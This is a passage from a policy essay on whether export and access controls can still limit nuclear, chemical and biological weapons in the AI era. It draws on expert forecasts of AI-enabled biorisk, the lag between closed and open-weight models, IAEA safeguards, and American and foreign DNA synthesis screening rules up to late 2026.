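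Allison and Herzog answer that his cases involved hardware, which was hard to absorb, whereas AI is a general-purpose tool already in commercial use, so a state would probably have people who know how to work with it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations. They add that nobody has to develop an AI system for weapons work, because companies improve their models at mathematics, coding and science for ordinary customers, and some of that ability carries over.

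Allison and Herzog's point about carry-over is strong, since general-purpose models now outscore specialists on written biology tests, though few customers asked for that ability. Their drone comparison is weaker, because racing a drone is similar to flying a military one, while using a chatbot at work is very different from running centrifuges. An AI assistant would not have fixed Libya's unsteady electricity supply, but it might have been more useful to Iraq, which had trained engineers but too few experienced ones. Allison and Herzog also expect AI to pass on tacit knowledge, but laboratory trials so far give only weak support for this.

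In the tighter controls that governments adopted after Iraq and the Khan network, Montgomery sees a system that corrects itself, while Allison and Herzog see one that acts only after something has gone wrong. Their model cannot show which reading is right, because it assumes that detection improves on fixed dates whatever the hiders do. If detection improved faster whenever hiders gained an advantage, the outcome would be closer to what Montgomery describes.

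His evidence has the opposite weakness, since it comes from technologies that spread over decades and gave governments time to react. A response as quick as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, which took just under a year and a half, would come well before the crossover under Disruptive AI but after it under Transformative AI.

### What weapons specialists expect

For *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year interviewing experts, holding a workshop and running a survey of about 150 questions. Each main question on nuclear weapons had 20 to 42 respondents, compared with 29 to 53 for biological weapons and 17 to 34 for chemical weapons.

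The first question in one framework is whether AI solves a problem that a weapons programme has. Scientists developed the older weapons decades ago, so a government with a proven method may gain little from a cleverer one. AI systems also learn from data, and data on weapons are scarce and often secret.

Bajema and Zarka distinguish the ability to build a weapon from the intention to build one. Experts told them that most armed groups and many states stick with methods they know, and that ordinary weapons are usually easier to get and control. They also ask which stage AI helps with: research, acquisition, production, turning the material into a weapon, or delivery. A programme has to complete every stage, so faster research may only mean that it gets stuck at a later stage sooner.

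Respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser" and is likely to help people with expertise and resources more than beginners. According to the study, the largest gain in biology and chemistry will probably go to people between these groups, such as trained scientists who know nothing about weapons. The main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is still the bomb material, which AI cannot supply. Many interviewees remarked that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

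Montgomery gets partial support from Bajema and Zarka, who observe that AI specialists and weapons scientists seldom work in the same team. This separation would slow a government that wanted to train its own system on secret data. It would matter less to engineers who consulted a commercial model, the case Allison and Herzog have in mind.

Most respondents came from the United States and its allies, and the study favoured people who advise governments, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared background. They rated statements instead of giving probabilities, so it will be hard to tell later who was right. Bajema and Zarka warn that the situation could change quickly if AI becomes able to do physical work through robots.

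### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Probabilities are easier to compare and, sometimes, to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The institute asked them to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how that estimate would change if AI gained certain abilities, and then if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

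| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The fivefold rise is more informative than the levels. Whether the probability is 0.3 or 1.5 per cent, the event probably will not happen in 2028, so that year's outcome will not show which figure was better.

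Some of the intermediate forecasts are easier to score, and they were wrong about both AI's test performance and its usefulness in the laboratory. Most participants thought AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues, also at the institute, later asked 77 forecasters about the Cambridge laboratory trial, and most overestimated how much AI would help beginners.

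That casts doubt on the 1.5 per cent figure, which is conditional on AI achieving a certain test result. AI had met that condition by the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is loose because the respondents differed and the question was broader, also covering outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage and explicitly including accidents. But it suggests that people worried less about the test result once a model had achieved it.

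After learning the trial's result, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged, and the group's median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said their forecast would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it.

In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold spread, so the median hides deep disagreement. The answers were much closer together in the second round, but by then respondents had seen one another's forecasts and the trial's result. People can converge in that way without becoming more accurate. Respondents also expected slow progress, forecasting that 11 per cent of beginners would succeed with AI in a repeat of the trial in 2030. Forecasters' predictions for the virology test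 were years too late, and this one could be too.

### How far open-weight models trail

For the forecast of 0.4 per cent with safeguards, the experts were told to assume that the most advanced models would stay proprietary, with their parameters unpublished. AI companies can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse only while customers must use the model on the companies' terms.

Pan and Cheng (2025) argued in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that powerful models people can run on their own computers put an end to detecting misuse and enforcing safety limits. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model of this kind. AI therefore spreads at its own rate, separate from that of centrifuges or DNA synthesis. The measure of that rate is the time between the best closed model and an equally able open-weight one.

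Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score and uses this to measure how long ago the best closed models reached the level of the best open-weight ones. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months; an earlier measurement had given three. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

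These figures don't include a lag for biology or chemistry, where it would matter most for weapons controls. Developers may also tune models to well-known public tests, which would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are in practical use. A group that has downloaded a large model still needs powerful computers to run it. All of these could make the effective lag longer than four months, but hardly as long as the decades that some nuclear controls lasted.

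Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. An American rule on access to American models would therefore deny China's developers a given ability for less than a year on average. Everyone else would then get it only if those developers published their models. The lag for everyone else thus depends partly on business decisions by a handful of companies, and it could lengthen suddenly if they stopped publishing.

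### What a lag of months leaves for access controls

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued against trying to keep dangerous AI abilities out of circulation. She thought it more realistic and less authoritarian to make good use of what she calls "adaptation buffers". *Helen Toner*, The Cognitive Revolution's page for a podcast interview with her, defines a buffer as the time between when an AI ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available. Society is supposed to use that time to prepare for misuse.

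In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a similar case a year earlier. They argued that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as more companies develop it, and that such limits block good uses along with harmful ones. They urged governments to also reduce the harm that a given AI ability would do once it had spread.

If the buffer lasts four to seven months, an access control delays each new ability once, by about that long. Companies can always keep their newest model behind safeguards, but that doesn't protect against tasks that last year's model could already help with. Weapons programmes take years, so a delay of about half a year would do little to stop one.

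Governments also make rules more slowly than open-weight models catch up. The Australia Group's 2003 list changes took nine months to become American law. At that pace, on Epoch's figures, an open-weight model could match a new AI ability before a rule agreed on the day the ability was first demonstrated took effect. Evidence also arrives late. By the time the Cambridge trial's results appeared, open-weight models had probably caught up with most of the models it tested, at least on general measures.

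The short lag undermines the limits on model weights that Allison and Herzog fall back on in their fastest scenario, where better detection achieves almost nothing. In the later *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write that AI companies can change global security faster than governments can design rules, and that companies' decisions about whether and how to release a model directly affect the risk.

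Losing control over access would matter more for some weapons than for others. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that governments could enforce nuclear controls, at great cost, because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. A freely available AI model doesn't remove that bottleneck, and plutonium, the alternative, is also hard to make. In biology, where skill is a larger part of the barrier, the experts' forecast of 0.4 per cent depended on both closed models and DNA screening. If open-weight models catch up within months, most of the protection would have to come from screening.

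Once a model is published, nobody can recall it or add safeguards to every copy, so a control has to take effect before release. Pan and Cheng propose a global tax on AI developers and consumers, based on how much a model could add to weapons risks. A company would pay less if it built in safety features or restricted access to its most dangerous models. They accept that nobody can yet measure a model's contribution to these risks precisely. The tax would also need to cover nearly every country with a capable AI company, because a single exempt developer could publish a model that anyone could download.

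## Where controls move when an older one weakens

Protection against biological weapons may come to depend on DNA screening, which governments turned to after older controls had weakened. They have made this kind of move before, usually keeping the old control and adding another at a different point on the route to a weapon.

### From centrifuge secrets to inspectors and satellites

Nuclear controls on enrichment have expanded to cover increasingly common things. They began with the secrecy agreement of 1960, then extended to listed parts and materials and, after the discoveries in Iraq in 1991, to ordinary industrial goods.

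In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a country can add to its ordinary safeguards. Until then, inspectors had mainly checked the nuclear material that a government declared. Under the protocol, the government must also report related research, uranium mines and workshops that make centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. More than 140 countries have brought it into force.

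By then inspectors were also swabbing surfaces for tiny particles of uranium and measuring how enriched they were. In 2003 swabs from Iranian sites contained highly enriched uranium that Iran denied making. Iran blamed contaminated second-hand parts from abroad, and tests on parts from Pakistan later supported much of that explanation. Swabs could therefore help trace equipment that had evaded export controls.

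The protocol is voluntary, and the countries of most concern have stayed out or left. North Korea never accepted it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016, under a nuclear deal with six powers. That deal also let the IAEA monitor the workshops where Iran made centrifuge rotors, which is about as far as a control can reach when a country builds its own machines. When Iran ended this access in 2021, the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

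Governments can gather intelligence and satellite images without a country's consent. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, about two years before it enriched any uranium there. Montgomery expects discoveries like this, but Kemp doubts that governments can rely on them. Iran still finished the plant, and the United States bombed it in 2025.

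Only North Korea is known to have built its first nuclear weapon since 1997. The new measures explain little of this, because most of the countries that accepted the protocol did not want a bomb. The measures also don't withhold technology or materials, so they are not chokepoints. They replace older controls as a way to detect weapons programmes, and they help only if other governments act on what they learn.

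### From chemicals to buyers and users

Chemical controls moved in a similar direction, from lists of precursors to reports on what factories make and sell. The Chemical Weapons Convention also added a check on end use. Before a member lets a company sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a country outside the convention, the buyer's government must certify that the chemicals are for permitted purposes and will not be resold. The check depends on that government's honesty.

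The convention's strongest inspection power is the challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any site in another member country, which cannot refuse it outright. Any member can ask for one, but no government is known to have done so, even over Syria. A government that did would risk finding nothing and inviting a retaliatory request.

In Syria, attention shifted to identifying who carried out chemical attacks. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW, and the following year the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention told the OPCW to identify those responsible itself. Its findings against Syrian government forces did not stop the government from hiding part of its chemical weapons programme, but they created a record that courts and other governments can use.

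### From pathogens to DNA orders

Controls on biological weapons at first focused on who held dangerous organisms. After an American obtained plague bacteria by post in 1995, Congress regulated transfers of listed pathogens. The 2001 anthrax letters, which caused 22 infections and five deaths according to the Hindustan Times, led to a second law that covered anyone who kept such organisms. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the letters, though outside experts questioned its evidence. If the FBI was right, the sender was someone the custody rules would have allowed to work with anthrax.

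Custody of a virus matters less once a laboratory can build the virus from DNA it orders. *Double-Edged DNA*, an early essay on the subject in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for responding with voluntary guidelines because regulations are slow to write and hard to change as technology moves. The American government took that approach. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), it issued voluntary guidance in 2010, the industry updated its own standards in 2017, and the government revised its guidance in 2023.

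Leading suppliers did screen. Gammack, an executive at one of them, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, and that a company that skips it may win the order instead. He has a commercial interest in rules that would burden those competitors, but the Institute for Progress reaches the same conclusion about two decades of voluntary measures. It cites tests in which researchers posed as suspicious customers. It says that critics disputed the method of one published study, but that unpublished studies supported that study's general finding that screening across the industry was inadequate.

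### Who has to screen in late 2026

The first American rule with any force was a condition on federal research funding. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), built on the voluntary guidance. Under the framework, anyone who received federal funds for life-science research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the health department's page on the rules, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

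The replacement framework was 15 months late. Under the old one, suppliers were still supposed to start judging sequences by function, as well as by resemblance to listed organisms, on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

The White House issued the new national policy on 5 November 2026, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, who have to check customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. NIST will also maintain the list of worrying sequences.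 A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

| American measure | Who has to obey it | Benchtop machines |
|---|---|---|
| Health department guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | The 2023 version asks makers to build in screening |
| White House framework, 2024 | Federally funded buyers, until agencies replaced it | Covers their sale |
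| National policy, November 2026 | Federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027 | Must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Export controls | Exporters | More capable machines need a licence to go abroad; no effect on sales at home |
| Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers, if Congress passes them | Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the final law to cover their makers |

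The 2026 policy binds only people who take federal money, so a company that sells solely to private customers has little reason to comply. A future president can revise the policy, and NIST's work under it depends on funding from Congress. That funding matters because screening software needs frequent updates to keep up with AI-designed sequences.

Only a law could cover everyone. The Senate bill, from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the House bill as narrower. The idea has support in both parties, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, lists a letter to the White House from five Republicans and five Democrats. Neither bill had passed by mid-November 2026, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative was already aiming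 for the next Congress. California's legislature has considered its own bill, AB 1864, but Gammack thinks a patchwork of state rules would be hard to run.

Other governments are at a similar stage. The European Commission included mandatory screening in its proposed Biotech Act, an otherwise largely deregulatory package that is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary, though the Institute for Progress notes that the government has since made mandatory screening a priority. New Zealand has introduced legislation.

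The institute also cites a British estimate, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, that each £1 spent on mandatory screening would save society £3.50. Most of that benefit would come from preventing pandemics, so the figure depends on how likely a deliberate pandemic is. Experts' forecasts of that probability have differed by a factor of 200.

### How many suppliers have to screen

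ChinaTalk warns that one poorly regulated supplier can become the loophole that defeats screening for everybody. The Institute for Progress disagrees, arguing that a buyer who cannot tell which companies screen risks an investigation with every order. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Because thieves could not tell which cars had the device, car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one.

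The institute modelled this with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande. Raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent of suppliers hardly reduced the risk, but the benefit rose quickly once coverage passed 50 to 60 per cent, and the institute set a target of 80 per cent. The model's inputs include guesses about how attackers would behave, which can't be checked against real cases because the institute knows of none in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a weapon. Car thieves may also be a poor guide, since they steal repeatedly for profit and a group planning one attack might accept a higher risk.

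Even so, the model is useful for judging the new rules. By the institute's count, the United States and the EU together have 36 per cent of the companies that sell gene-length DNA. If both made screening compulsory and every company complied, coverage would still be well below the range where screening brings much benefit in the model. Adding China would raise coverage to 69 per cent. Voluntary screening elsewhere would help, but only 67 per cent of the companies are outside China, so coverage cannot reach the 80 per cent target unless some Chinese suppliers screen too.

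American purchasing rules may reach some suppliers abroad. The institute spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that rules on access to the American market may spread screening abroad through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies come to shape the rules that cover them. The German supplier's decision shows that market access can influence a foreign company, but a company with few American customers would not have the same incentive. ChinaTalk therefore wants the two governments to discuss screening in their talks, and argues that neither has a strong reason to oppose it.

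The 2026 policy is also hard to reconcile with the institute's advice against publicly listing the companies that screen, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified. A nationwide law would largely avoid this problem.

### Machines, automated laboratories and AI models

Benchtop synthesizers still make only short strands, and few laboratories have good reason to buy one, so governments have time to write rules before the machines matter much. In 2024 export controls were the only law that applied to them, and the Institute for Progress noted that someone had already violated those controls. The new American policy goes much further by requiring outside authorisation before each job. A machine that checks sequences by itself can block a job but cannot alert anyone, whereas outside authorisation works much like the check at a commercial supplier.

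Some laboratories keep their machines off the internet to protect secrets. The institute describes a method in which a central service approves a job and the user carries the approval to the machine on a small physical key. The screening organisation SecureDNA has already built such a system. The American policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The materials a machine consumes offer a second point of control. The one enzymatic machine on sale in 2024 used its maker's own supplies, so the maker stayed in touch with each customer after the sale, much as a centrifuge supplier does through spare parts. The institute has recommended standard checks on these supplies. This control would weaken if other companies began selling equivalent supplies. In 2026, the institute counted fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA screening and none working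 full-time on the security of benchtop machines.

Automated laboratories have attracted fewer rules. Their operators see what each customer requests and could check it as DNA companies check orders, but instructions for an experiment are harder to compare with a list than a DNA sequence is. The American screening policy covers purchases of DNA and machines, not laboratory services. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a separate policy that makes researchers, institutions and funders responsible for reporting risks. That policy could cover some work in automated laboratories.

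AI developers provide the newest controls. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate software to block them, and sometimes give fuller access only to users they have vetted. Companies wrote most of these rules themselves and can change them. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. They may doubt that controls on models will be enough, but their companies would also bear little of the burden, which ChinaTalk observes would fall mainly on DNA suppliers.

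### Whether the newer controls are still chokepoints

The newer controls meet the three tests of a usable chokepoint unevenly.

| What the control covers | Would a programme badly miss it? | Few suppliers? | Can anyone detect its movement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed centrifuge parts | Yes, for advanced machines; less for basic ones | Yes, at first | Yes |
| Dual-use industrial goods | Sometimes; substitutes exist | No | Only if the buyer looks odd |
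| Common precursors | Yes, but it can often buy elsewhere | No | Only if the order looks odd |
| Made-to-order DNA | Yes, on the routes that need it | About 200, mostly in three jurisdictions | Yes, where suppliers check |
| Benchtop machines | Not while mail-order DNA is easier to get | Yes | The sale, yes; each use only if the machine reports it |
| Automated laboratories | Not if it has a laboratory and skilled staff | Probably, for now | Yes, by the operator |
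| AI models | Unclear for beginners; less for experts | Only for the newest models | Only while the developer runs the model |

Controls on made-to-order DNA rate as the strongest of the biological controls, and as stronger than those on nuclear dual-use goods, which have been in place since 1992. A DNA order contains the sequence itself, whereas an order for a machine tool reveals little about its purpose. So controls have not steadily weakened.

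Optimists can point to a long run of responses as evidence of Montgomery's self-correcting system, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test and the Additional Protocol after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. DNA screening improves on this pattern because governments are acting before any known attack, but they have been slow. Sixteen years passed between the first American guidance and a policy with tested software and serious penalties, and suppliers to private customers are still free to ignore that policy.

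The pessimistic view is that each new layer of control falls closer to ordinary industry, so it burdens more honest people and restrains fewer dangerous ones. In 1966 fewer than 500 Americans had clearance for centrifuge secrets, but dual-use lists affect car makers, DNA screening affects biology laboratories everywhere, and limits on AI models affect anyone who uses a chatbot. More users mean more false alarms and more pressure to relax the rules. Suppliers with thin profits are affected most. A 1,000-base gene can now cost as little as $70, and the Institute for Progress cites a study in which checking one customer by hand cost $14.04.

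That study also found that AI could do the check for $1.18, at least as accurately as a person. Checking therefore need not become more expensive as it reaches more people, and checking customers may become much cheaper. The pessimists have a stronger case about compliance, because controls that rely on consent work best on those who least intend to make a weapon. Iran could end inspectors' access to its workshops, and a DNA company without federally funded customers can ignore the American policy.

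Detecting weapons programmes after they start made up for some of the weakness of nuclear export controls, but it is much harder in biology. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Years later, investigators mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line downwind of a military plant. If a state could hide the source of an outbreak in a large city, inspectors have little hope of spotting a small laboratory from the heat it gives off. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

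Nuclear officials who lose control of centrifuges can still monitor uranium, but biology has no obvious equivalent to fall back on if controls on DNA fail. The Institute for Progress and its partners examined more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. The institute therefore treats DNA screening as a way to gain time for vaccines, drugs and protective equipment, which limit the damage from a weapon rather than prevent people from making one. These take years to reach everyone. Even in the fastest vaccine rollout in history, against Covid-19, poor countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies.
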